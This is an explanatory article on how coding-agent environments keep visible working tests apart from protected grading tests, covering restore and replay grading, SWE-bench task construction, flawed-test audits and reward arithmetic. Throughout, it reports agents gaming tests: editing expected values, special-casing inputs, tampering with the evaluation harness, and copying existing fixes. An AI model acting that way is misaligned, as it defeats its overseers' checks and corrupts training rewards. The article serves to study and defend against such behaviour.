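# Visible Working Tests and Protected Grading Tests in Coding Environments

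## Why a coding environment keeps two copies of its tests

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by using tools to open and edit files, run commands, and read the output until it submits a result. It usually works in a repository, the folder that holds a project's source code, documentation, tests, and change history. A coding environment packages a repository with a written task and a procedure for scoring the agent's result. Researchers use these environments to compare agents, and AI developers use them to train models.

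The scoring usually uses unit tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. The test passes if the two match. Otherwise it fails and typically prints both values. A project's tests are collectively called its test suite. Programmers run the suite while they work because a failing test helps them find the fault, and it helps an agent in the same way.

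In training, the suite is also used to score the model's attempts. Under reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each update makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is the reward. A test-based reward is commonly 1 if every required test passes and 0 if any fails. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes this signal as the one developers widely regard as most reliable for repository tasks, and automated pipelines can produce it at scale. However, the tests can accept an incorrect solution (a false positive), so that training reinforces the wrong behaviour, or reject a correct one (a false negative), so that training penalises good work. Reward hacking means obtaining a high score in a way the designer did not intend, and the Qwen Team treat it as a special kind of false positive that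 the agent actively brings about.

The agent should be able to run the tests at will, read them and add its own when it uses them for feedback, but a score proves little if the agent could have rewritten the tests behind it. In a software company, a colleague would normally review a change to the tests before accepting it, but automatic scoring has no such reviewer. Many environments therefore keep two copies. The agent can read, run and often edit the working copy in its workspace. The grading copy stays out of the agent's reach, and a restore step replaces the agent's version with it before the environment computes the score.

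### A small example

An agent might have to write a function, `to_minutes`, that converts a duration such as "1h30m" into minutes, here 90. The working copy has five tests. The agent's first attempt reads only the first number and the letter after it, so it passes four tests and fails the fifth.

| Input | Expected value | First attempt returns |
|---|---|---|
| "45m" | 45 | 45 |
| "0m" | 0 | 0 |
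| "2h" | 120 | 120 |
| "10h" | 600 | 600 |
| "1h30m" | 90 | 60 |

The agent might fix the function so that it adds up the minutes from every number-letter pair. It might instead open the test file and change the expected value from 90 to 60. Or it might special-case the input by adding a line such as `if text == "1h30m": return 90` and leaving the rest of the function wrong. Each of these changes produces five passing tests in the working copy.

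Changing an expected value can be honest. If the test had required 130 minutes because of a typing error, correcting it would have been good work, and programmers update tests whenever a program's intended behaviour changes. The term "test editing" covers both honest and dishonest changes. Here, though, the expected value of 90 was correct, and the edit only hides the failure.

The meaning of the score depends on which tests produce it. Suppose the designer also has a sixth test, hidden from the agent, which checks that "2h15m" gives 135.

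| The agent's move | Working copy | Clean copy of the same five tests | Unseen test on "2h15m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the code | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | passes |
| Changes 90 to 60 in the test | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | fails (returns 120) |
| Special-cases "1h30m" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | fails (returns 120) |

### Reading, changing, and being graded on the same tests

Words like "hidden" and "protected" tend to run together three decisions that a designer can make separately.

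Whether the agent can *read* the tests determines how much it learns from a failure and how easily it can special-case them. As a middle option, a designer can let the agent run a test and see only whether it passed. The designer can keep the agent from *changing* the tests used for scoring by locking the files, or by letting the agent edit them and discarding the edits at scoring time. The *grading tests* may also differ from the ones the agent worked with. Held-out tests, like the one on "2h15m", are grading tests whose contents the agent never sees during the task.

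A clean copy of the five visible tests catches the altered 90. It misses the special case, because the restored test still checks only "1h30m". Locking the test files also misses the special case, and it stops the agent from adding useful tests to them. The held-out test catches both, but only while the agent can't access it. A held-out test is no more secure than a visible one if the agent can find and write to its folder.

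The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of misbehaviour differ in frequency. The Qwen Team report that an automated review of one Qwen model's training rollouts flagged overfitting to visible tests in 30% of them and tampering with tests in 3.69%.

### What program repair had already run into

Both problems are older than language-model agents. GenProg, first described in 2009, repaired bugs in C programs by simulated evolution. It made random patches by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program, ran each patched version on a test suite, and bred further patches from those that passed more tests, until one passed every test. The tests were its only definition of correct behaviour. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's developers, recalls that this was controversial at the time.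 It also concedes that a test suite is only a partial specification, so it is always possible to write a program that passes the tests but violates the full specification.

Evolutionary search produced such programs, and it also produced one that bypassed the tests altogether. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who work with evolving programs. In one experiment, the researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched the ideal output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, but inspection showed that they were still plainly broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and without those files the scoring code gave full marks to that program and all of its peers. The slides for *Advances in Automated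 Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a keynote by Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, summarize what appears to be the same incident as deleting the trusted output and then outputting nothing.

When many attempts share one set of grading files, a single attempt that tampers with them can falsify the scores of attempts that did not. This is the main worry for anyone who trains a model. A grading copy that the programs under test could not modify would have prevented the tampering.

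It would not have helped in two other cases from Weimer's talk, because neither repair altered a test. In the first, the tests for a sorting program checked only whether its output was in order, and GenProg repaired the program by making it return an empty list every time. In the second, a small web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to a server. GenProg closed the hole by removing POST support, which none of the five tests checked. Adding tests solved both problems, and the web server needed only one more to get a good repair.

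Researchers could not tell how common such repairs were while they used the same suite to build a patch and to judge it. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues used a separate suite for each step. They gathered 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming course. Each program had a suite of six to nine tests that the instructor wrote from the specification, and an independent suite that the researchers generated, mostly automatically, from a correct solution. The researchers gave the instructor's tests to GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, and ran the other suite only on patches that passed every test the tool had received.

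For both tools, the median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, a visible-hidden gap (the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests) of 25 percentage points. Test suites with better coverage narrowed the gap. When a program passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were more likely to break behaviour checked by the held-out tests than to fix it.

One of the assignments shows how this happens. Students had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers. One nearly correct submission failed one of the instructor's seven tests and one of the six generated tests. This time Smith and colleagues gave GenProg the generated suite and held back the instructor's. One resulting patch in effect made the function return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six generated tests had a second number smaller than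 the first, and the third number happened to be the median in that test, so the patch passed all six. On the instructor's suite, the patch fixed the original failure but introduced two new ones, leaving the program worse than before.

The students never saw the instructor's tests, but an automatic grader told them how many their program had passed, and they could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline. Their final programs also did worse on the held-out suite, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. Keeping a test's contents secret evidently does not prevent overfitting when people can keep revising their programs in response to the score. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the programs were tiny and written by beginners, so the 75% figure should not be applied to large repositories or to current models. But the method has lasted. Le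 Goues and colleagues list separate held-out tests among the standard ways of checking a repair, and note that newer machine-learning work still relies on tests to evaluate its fixes.

### How a real code change becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the format that many coding environments now follow. It draws on pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project. A pull request that fixes a bug often contains both the fix and new tests that show it works. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's test files.

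A script then split each change by file path. Edits to files with a word such as "test" in the path became the test patch, and all other edits became the gold patch, which is the reference fix. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code at the base commit, which is the state of the repository before either patch.

To choose tests for grading, Jimenez and colleagues ran each candidate task's tests twice, first with only the test patch applied and then with the gold patch added. Tests that fail in the first run and pass in the second are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check that the issue is resolved. Tests that pass in both runs are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check that existing behaviour still works. The researchers removed candidates that had no fail-to-pass test, as well as candidates whose tests call functions that only the gold patch introduces, since a solver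 could hardly guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks.

The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test. Because a single test often checks the new behaviour, an agent that could read that test could easily special-case it. This is a good reason to withhold the test patch, as the format does.

A patch succeeds only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test that is missing from the results counts as failed, so deleting a test that the patch would fail doesn't help. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), which uses the official scoring service, notes that a partial fix therefore scores the same as no valid patch. However, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. As a result, a patch can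 pass even if it breaks something that the project's other test files would have caught.

In this format, the repository for the duration example would contain the four tests that already pass, and the issue text would report that "1h30m" comes out as 60. The test patch would contain the tests on "1h30m" and perhaps "2h15m" as fail-to-pass tests, which the agent never sees. The four old tests would serve as pass-to-pass tests.

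Later work has kept the split and put more effort into the tests. OpenAI hired 93 developers to remove tasks with overly specific or irrelevant tests, which left the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories. They ran the tests on the reference solution several times to exclude unstable ones, sent the rest to human reviewers, and told the agent which function names the tests expect. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists variants for other programming languages and for bugs in visual interfaces. The split is also used to produce training data. The Qwen Team's pipeline separates a pull request into a fix patch and a test patch, checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and uses the pass/fail result as the reward.

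The biggest change since 2023 is in what the agent can do with the tests. In the original experiments, a model received the issue and a selection of files and wrote a patch without running anything, so the tests were used only for grading. Deng and colleagues instead had engineers prepare each environment so that an agent can run the project's tests from the start. These include the older versions of files that the test patch will later modify. If the agent adds its own test to one of those files, the grader will then change the same file.

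## How an agent's work is moved onto clean tests and graded

At the end of a rollout, an agent's workspace usually contains more than a fix. The agent may also have edited a test, left scratch files, installed a package, or started a program that is still running. Only the fix should count towards the score, so after the agent stops, a separate program called the grader combines the agent's source code with the clean tests and runs the tests.

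### The procedure step by step

In its fullest form, the procedure fits into a few lines:

```
changes = diff(original_repository, agent_workspace)
kept    = changes to files that are not on the restore list

repo = fresh copy of original_repository
if kept does not apply to repo:
    return 0
apply test_patch to repo

results = run(fail_to_pass + pass_to_pass, in repo)
return 1 if every named test passed, else 0
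```

A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a project, file by file. The grader removes from the diff the agent's changes to any file on the restore list, which lists the files that must come from the grading copy. It then starts from a fresh copy of the repository at the base commit, applies the rest of the diff, adds the test patch, and runs the named tests.

Discarding the agent's version of a test file before applying the test patch prevents conflicts between them. A patch locates each edit partly by the lines around it, so if the agent has written its own test where the test patch inserts one, the patch may no longer fit. Adding the test patch last also keeps the held-out tests out of the agent's environment during the rollout. File permissions and separate containers (isolated environments with their own files and processes) can enforce that separation.

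In *One to More, More to One*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train separate expert models for three groups of repositories and then combine them into one model. Their grading protocol closely follows this outline. The grader extracts the agent's source patch and removes unsupported binary changes and known by-products of running the environment. It then starts a fresh sandbox from the same stored image, resets the repository to the base commit, applies the cleaned patch, and only then adds the held-out test patch and runs the tests. Because the grader never scores the agent's own workspace, the agent's edits to visible tests, changed shell settings, installed packages and background processes cannot affect the score.

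*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar order for security tasks. The agent has to build a feature in a real repository, and hidden tests check whether the new code leaves a security hole. The agent and the grader run in separate environments. Before applying the solution, the grader discards the agent's edits to any file that the tests use. The security tests are added only during grading, in a fresh container.

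The official SWE-bench grader receives a patch instead of a workspace, so it too begins with a clean environment. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the grader prepares the task's image, applies the model's patch, runs the tests, and grades the results. The *Harness API*, which reproduces the grader's source code, shows that the evaluation scripts end with a `git checkout` command that resets the test files. The task counts as unresolved if the model's patch or the test patch fails to apply, or if the reset fails.

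### Restoring in place or replaying elsewhere

A shorter variant stays in the agent's workspace and replaces only the test files:

```
for each file on the restore list:
    copy the clean version over the agent's version
results = run(fail_to_pass + pass_to_pass, in agent_workspace)
```

*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on office, terminal and coding tasks together, and uses one of the two approaches for each of its two kinds of coding task. In the bug-repair tasks, the grader restores the protected test files and then runs the task's verification script, which returns 1 or 0. In the CodeWorld tasks, where the agent builds a larger feature from a written specification, the grader applies the agent's patch in an isolated environment and runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests there.

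The duration example shows how the variants differ. Suppose `to_minutes` is in `duration.py` and its five tests are in `test_duration.py`. The grading copy of the test file has those five tests plus the sixth, on "2h15m". The agent has tidied `duration.py` without fixing the fault, changed the expected value for "1h30m" from 90 to 60, and installed a library for handling dates. All five tests pass in its workspace.

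If the grader restores in place, it copies the clean test file over the agent's version. This brings back the expected value of 90 and adds the sixth test. The function still returns 60 for "1h30m" and 120 for "2h15m", so two tests fail and the reward is 0. The date library is still installed, but it doesn't affect the result.

If the grader replays the patch instead, it drops the change to `test_duration.py`, applies the change to `duration.py` in a fresh copy of the repository, and adds the clean tests. The same two tests fail, and the reward is again 0. The date library is missing this time, but that doesn't affect the result because the function is broken anyway. A correct function that imported the library would have passed after an in-place restore but crashed after a replay, unless the patch also declared the new dependency and the grader installed it.

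| What the agent leaves behind | Restore in place | Replay in a fresh copy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed value in a listed test file | disappears | disappears |
| Changed source code | stays | stays, if the patch can carry it |
| New test file of its own | stays, but does not count | stays or disappears, but does not count |
| Installed package | stays | disappears |
| Running process or changed shell setting | stays | disappears |
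| Changed configuration file missing from the restore list | stays | stays |

Replay is stricter than an in-place restore because it keeps only what is in the patch, while an in-place restore keeps everything except what is on a removal list. Designers therefore have fewer things to anticipate with replay. However, replay can lose legitimate work that a text patch cannot carry. For example, a protocol that strips out binary changes could not be used to grade a task whose solution includes a new image or a compiled data file.

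### What the restore step guarantees

In both variants, the altered 60 doesn't affect the score, because the grader runs the clean version of every file on the restore list, whatever the agent does to it.

Even clean tests may miss a special case or reject a correct solution. They can also give different results for the same work. Wang and colleagues graded 3,190 rollouts twice, once with each of two sets of security tests. In 351 cases, the repository's own functional tests failed in only one of the two gradings.

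Grading on clean tests also doesn't show where the code came from. *The Verification Horizon* points out that test-based rewards depend only on the final state of the repository. In one early training run by Zhang and colleagues, the model copied or recovered an existing implementation of the target code, for example from a leftover build folder. This happened in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. Such code passes clean tests because it works. Zhang and colleagues responded by removing the leftover copies from the environment.

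Zhao and colleagues treat looking up the existing fix as a separate problem from tampering with the tests. They strip later commits from the repository's history before the agent starts. Afterwards they search the full record of the agent's actions for attempts to fetch the fix from outside, and they score any confirmed case 0, even if every test passed.

### Which files belong on the restore list

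The guarantee covers only the files on the list, and it is hard to decide which files belong there. A test file usually depends on other files, such as fixtures (shared code or data that set up the conditions for tests), helper modules, or files of expected outputs. Configuration files can also determine which tests run and how. A change to any of these can alter a test's outcome even if the test file itself is intact.

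If the duration project kept its expected values in a separate data file, the agent's 60 would be in that file. A restore list with only `test_duration.py` would bring back a clean test that reads the wrong value. Replaying the patch would not help by itself, because the patch includes the changed data file.

The Qwen Team's figures suggest that the gap matters in practice. The review flagged test tampering in 3.69% of rollouts and tampering with the evaluation harness, which runs the tests and reports the results, in 8.25%. A list limited to test files would miss the more frequent kind. Harness tampering does not seem to have helped agents pass in this environment, which the team had already hardened. About 41% of the rollouts with harness tampering passed, compared with 60% of all rollouts. But agents may tamper mainly on tasks they cannot solve, so the comparison does not show that the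 attempts were harmless.

A longer list can become too broad and delete legitimate work. A filter that drops every path containing the letters "test" would also drop a source file called `latest.py`. Some libraries include testing tools for their users, so an issue may ask for a change to a testing module. Configuration is harder still, because the same file often lists the packages the program needs and holds the settings for its test runner. If the grader restores that file, a correct feature may fail because its new dependency is gone, but keeping the agent's version also keeps the agent's test settings.

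Wang and colleagues met the same ambiguity when they split historical security fixes into program changes and test changes. They sort files by path first, then use a language model to classify the unclear ones. They note that a filename is not enough to classify dependency and configuration changes, which may affect the program, the test setup or both. They also discard any edits a solution makes to "files used by the tests". This rule is broader than a list of test files and closer to what the guarantee requires, but someone still has to work out which files the tests use, and a file that the program also uses does not clearly belong to either group.

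They apply the rule in reverse to the agent that writes their security tests. They keep only the new test files it adds and remove any changes it makes to files that the reference fix touches. Otherwise, the agent could alter the code that its tests are meant to check.

Old build outputs can also cause grading errors. In many JavaScript and TypeScript projects, the tests run a compiled version of the program instead of the source files that the agent edits. If the grader applies the agent's patch without rebuilding the project, the tests may run the old code, and a correct fix then has no effect on the score. Wang and colleagues therefore delete old outputs and rebuild the project before they validate a task.

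Grading the reference fix as though an agent had submitted it gives a partial check. SWE-bench's grader has an option for this, and Zhao and colleagues repeat the run several times to weed out tasks with unstable tests. If the reference fix fails after going through the same filter as an agent's work, the restore list may be too broad or the environment may be broken. A pass is less informative. It cannot reveal a list that is too narrow, because the developers who wrote the fix had no reason to tamper with anything. The list could also still be too broad, since another correct solution might change a file that the reference fix left alone.

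### From test results to a reward

In the last step, the grader checks whether every required test passed. It has to get the results from the test run's log, and log formats vary from project to project, so SWE-bench has dozens of parsers that turn logs into a table of test names and outcomes. The grader then looks up each name on the task's two lists in that table. It labels a patch a partial success if the patch passes all of the pass-to-pass tests but only some of the fail-to-pass tests, though the label does not change the all-or-nothing result.

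A skipped pass-to-pass test does not count against the patch, but a skipped fail-to-pass test counts as failed because it gives no evidence that the issue is resolved. According to a comment in the code, a patch could otherwise earn full marks if every fail-to-pass test were skipped.

Missing tests normally count as failures, but for some tasks the grader counts only reported failures, so a missing test passes. A suite that never started, perhaps because a browser failed to launch, would then appear to pass every test, so the grader also checks for signs that the suite ran. Since the submitted code can write to the log, the grader compares the log with the test command's exit status, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. If the exit status indicates an error but the log shows no failed test, the grader rejects the run.

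When Wang and colleagues rechecked their logs for mistakes at this stage, they found 36 Python solutions with a recorded pass even though a security test had failed. In some cases the parser had missed a summary line in an unusual format. In others the grader had only counted failures and passed any solution whose count was within an established baseline. Named lists avoid the counting error because each required test has to pass individually. Restoring the tests would not have prevented either mistake, because the tests were already clean and their results were correct.

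In training, the reward matters through comparison with other attempts at the same task. Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both run eight rollouts per task and use a method called RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". It takes the reward of each rollout and subtracts the average reward of the other seven:

A_i = R_i − (1/7) × (sum of the other seven rewards)

Here R_i is the reward of rollout i, and A_i is its advantage. Training makes the behaviour in rollout i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

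Suppose none of the eight rollouts fixes `to_minutes`, but one changes 90 to 60 in the test file. If the grader used the agent's test file, that rollout would have a reward of 1 and an advantage of 1, the largest possible, and the seven honest failures would each have an advantage of −1/7. The update would then favour the edit over honest attempts. With the clean test file, all eight rewards and advantages are 0, so the reward contributes nothing to the update.

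The same arithmetic makes it important to distinguish server crashes from failed solutions. If a crash counted as an ordinary 0, it could lower the average for the other rollouts and make them look better than they were. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave crashed rollouts out of both the average and the update. If an agent runs out of time or steps, they still grade what it has produced, but multiply the reward by 0.8. SWE-bench measures performance and does not train on the result, so it handles infrastructure faults differently. It flags a likely fault for inspection but still counts the task as unresolved, which keeps the denominator the same.

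## How the two copies come to disagree

A clean grading copy prevents the agent's edits to the tests from affecting the score, but it does not guarantee that the score is right. In the duration example, the two copies disagreed because the agent had changed 90 to 60, and the grading copy gave the correct result. But an honest agent can also pass every visible test and score 0, or leave a visible test failing and score 1. The cause may be the tests, the task description, or the conditions of the grading run.

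| | Grading copy passes | Grading copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy passes | A correct solution, or a false positive that both copies miss | An incorrect solution that the visible tests missed or the agent hid, or a false negative, such as a correct solution with a differently worded error message |
| Working copy fails | A correct solution that breaks an outdated visible test, or a false positive, such as a patch that breaks something the grader does not check | An incorrect solution, or a false negative, such as correct code that needs a service missing from both environments |

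Each of the four cells can hold correct and incorrect solutions. A disagreement is weak evidence of anything until someone finds its cause.

### Tests from before and after the fix

Developers wrote the visible tests while the bug was still in the code, and the tests passed anyway. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found that the existing suites for SWE-bench's tasks run 70% of the lines that the reference fix changes, yet an average of 0.0 existing tests per task go from failing to passing when the fix is applied. An agent that submitted the repository untouched would usually see no new failures in its working copy and then score 0. In the duration project, it would pass all four old tests.

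The grading tests come from the same pull request as the fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit, points out that such tests can be too strict, because the people who wrote them wanted to check one specific change and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

Tests can also be too loose, for much the same reason. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a case from SWE-bench Verified, django-11276, in which the fix changes how the function `escape()` writes certain characters. A second function, `urlize()`, has to reverse that escaping before it processes web addresses, so the developers updated both. One agent updated only `escape()`. Its incorrect patch passed both copies of the tests because, according to the paper, no test exercises the path through `urlize()`.

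*SWE-ABS* (2026) applied strengthened tests to 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. All of the patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, but the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since added tests can overfit to the reference implementation, as *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) notes.

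### Honest changes to existing tests

Some tasks require changing an existing test. Suppose a new issue asks `to_minutes` to raise an error for "0m". The old test expects 0, so a correct solution fails in the working copy until the agent updates the test. This is common in real projects. Mündler and colleagues found that the reference fix breaks 1.5 existing tests per task on average, though a few tasks with hundreds of broken tests raise that average. In 28% of cases, the developers' own test changes modify existing test functions.

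The restore step discards the agent's update to the test, which usually does no harm. The developers had to make the same update, so the grading copy already expects the error. An agent that trusted the old test and kept returning 0 fails the grading test.

Conflicts arise when the agent and the developers change the same file. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, describes a task that requires replacing an old configuration setting with a new one. Every correct patch also updates a sample configuration file that the tests read, and the hidden test patch edits that file too. The original grader restored test code but not data files like this one, so the test patch could not be applied and the run failed. Such conflicts caused 44 failed runs across two models. Once the grader restored every file that the test patch touches,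 they caused none.

Adding tests can also make an existing test fail. In a case from *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), an agent wrote four valid tests for a bug in Catch2, a C++ testing framework. All four failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code. But Catch2 has a test that compares the output of its test suite with a saved copy, and the new tests changed the output, so the comparison failed even with the developers' own fix in place. A coding environment that leaves the agent's new tests in the project while it runs the pass-to-pass tests could reject a correct fix in the same way.

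### Requirements that the task never states

A hidden test can depend on a name, a string or a behaviour that the agent had no way to learn. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. In pylint-4551, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers created for their fix and which does not appear in the issue. A solution with the same logic under another name fails because the tests cannot import that function. In sympy-18199, the pull request fixed three issues in one function, but the task description includes only the third. Models often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

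Tests that require exact wording cause the same trouble. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) cites astropy-13033, where the issue asks for an error message that names the missing columns, but the test accepts only the developers' exact sentence. At the extreme, the description and the tests are unrelated. In one task from the project DVC, the pull request linked to the wrong issue, so the agent reads about a different problem from the one fixed by the code change that defines the task.

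SWE-bench Pro tries to prevent this by giving the agent more information. Besides the problem statement, each task has a list of requirements that human writers based on the tests. Where necessary, it also has an interface section with the names, signatures and file paths of new functions. If a test checks for a particular log message, a requirement gives the message. Deng and colleagues then removed both additions and ran two models on the problem statement alone.

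| Model | With requirements and interface | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost about two-thirds of their successes. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false negatives. With less guidance, agents submit more varied solutions, especially for new features, while the unit tests accept only a narrow set. That is plausible, but a detailed specification also makes a task easier, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. One published example names the files to change, the functions to use and when a fallback should apply, and an agent without that list may well have built something incomplete. Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the extra failures were correct solutions.

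The additions did not solve the problem either. Dan and colleagues still found 141 tasks in the public set whose main defect was an unstated requirement. In one, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac and fall back to the folder name when an application's own name is unreadable. Two of the four agent setups in their audit reported "Sample.app" as instructed, but the test expected "Sample". Once the instruction included removing the suffix, all five systems the team tried solved the task.

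Instructions can also state too much and give the solution away. Another 22 tasks had instructions that leaked details of the tests or the solution, for instance by describing the reference patch file by file. The engineers who repaired them followed the rule that if a hidden test checks a behaviour the reference patch adds, the instruction must state that behaviour but not how the patch implements it. If a test checked how the developers had written their code, the engineers could not repair the task under this rule, so the team discarded it.

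### Differences in the grading run

The same code and tests can also give different results on different machines or days. When Mündler and colleagues ran SWE-bench's reference fixes, 311 of the 2,294 either failed some of their own tests or could not be graded without errors. Some Django tests made web requests that occasionally returned a server error, and some slow SymPy tests ran out of time. The team's own setup may have caused some of these problems, but other groups have had similar ones on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 16 tasks as excluded for not running reliably on its infrastructure, typically because a test needs the network or the repository doesn't work with the package versions specified for it.

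A test can break because time passes. Deng and colleagues had to remove some tests from SWE-bench Pro that required the year to be 2025. Rerunning those tests on the day of release would not have revealed the problem.

Repeated runs find many unstable tests. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which lists external services, time-sensitive checks, race conditions and random data among the usual causes, runs each suite three times and drops any test whose result changes. But a test that fails once in a hundred runs has a 97% chance of passing all three. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single random failure is then enough to reject a correct patch. The median SWE-bench task has 52 required tests, and if each failed at random once in a thousand runs, a correct patch would score 0 about 5% of the time. An incorrect patch is less likely to be accepted by chance, because the random pass would have to occur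 on the test that should have caught it.

Sometimes the agent's ordinary work causes the disagreement. Python keeps compiled copies of source files and reuses a copy if the size and timestamp of the source still match. Dan and colleagues found that when an agent set its changes aside with `git stash` and then restored them, a compiled copy of the old code could remain whose recorded size and timestamp matched the restored source, so the grader ran the old code. In 13 other runs, an agent rebuilt a compiled module with the Node.js version its tooling supplied, and the grader crashed on the module because it used a different version.

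Most of these faults cause the tests to reject correct work. One exception was a parser for JavaScript test results that dropped some failures on 47 tasks, which could let an incorrect patch pass.

### What audits of the grading tests found

In OpenAI's 2024 screening for SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In the February 2026 audit, the company re-examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

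The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% the tests enforced specific implementation details, in 18.8% they checked functionality that the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 are sound. The audit can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole benchmark, because it covered only tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since those would mostly belong to tasks that models pass.

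In *PAIChecker*, Wang and colleagues instead read all 500 tasks and compared each pull request with its issue. They found a mismatch in 68 (13.6%). The most common category was a defective pull request, whose tests may enforce a bug or check only part of a fix. Mismatches were more common among the hardest tasks. Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved, 41.2% were mismatched, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

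After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Five months later it audited that benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents with access to the repositories examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, marking 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they marked 249 (34.1%) as broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature. This was the most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

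Dan and colleagues' repair is the most thorough of these efforts. They repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%, but that figure probably overstates how many tasks gave wrong grades. For 223 of them, only the grading files changed, often so that the grader would run one package's tests instead of the whole repository's, and many of these tasks had probably been giving correct grades already. To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch solved the task from the text alone, and the solution had to pass the unchanged hidden tests. The best system now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which is better evidence than the 66% that flaws in the tasks caused much of what had looked like the limit of the models' ability.

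### What flawed tests do in training

Collections of training tasks usually get a much lighter check than these benchmarks. The reference fix must pass the tests and the original code must fail them, which shows only that the reward is attainable.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks in the SWE-bench format. (They are a different team from the one behind *Maco-RL*.) Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every assertion (a single check within a test) in the fail-to-pass tests and flagged those that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged assertion, an agent wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the disputed detail, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a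 witness that the model that wrote it considered a reasonable reading of the issue. When the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's witnesses and debated, which cleared 171 of 374 disputed tasks.

Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct work. Running the tests proves that they reject the witness, but whether the witness is reasonable is a judgment, so two of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the verdicts. Both agreed that the issue and repository left the disputed detail open for 33 of 45 flagged assertions. Of the 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher said this of only three and the other of only one. The audit probably overcounts somewhat.

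The team then tested which of these flaws affect training. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model using GRPO, a close relative of RLOO, with eight attempts per group. Only groups with mixed rewards produce a gradient, the signal that updates the model, so the team tracked those groups during training on 512 original tasks. Of the tasks the untrained model had never solved in eight tries, 74% (57 tasks) were flawed. These 57 supplied only 0.9% of the groups with a gradient, because nearly every attempt at them scored 0. Another 85 flawed tasks, which the model sometimes solved, supplied 19.5% of those groups, or 12.2% counting only flaws that both models confirmed.

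For example, in pandas-53409 the task is to add a warning when a program uses an outdated kind of input. The issue doesn't give the warning's text, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and scored 1, while four others failed only this test. Subtracting the group's average reward of 0.25 gives the two matching attempts +0.75 and the other six, including those four, −0.25. The update therefore reinforces recalling a sentence from pandas rather than fixing the issue.

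The 19.5% figure overstates the damage because a flawed task does not mislabel every attempt. To see how often the disputed assertions changed the result, Zhang and colleagues removed them from the tests of 20 such tasks and regraded the failed attempts. About 30% of those attempts then passed, and 26 of the 49 gradient-carrying groups contained at least one of these newly passing attempts.

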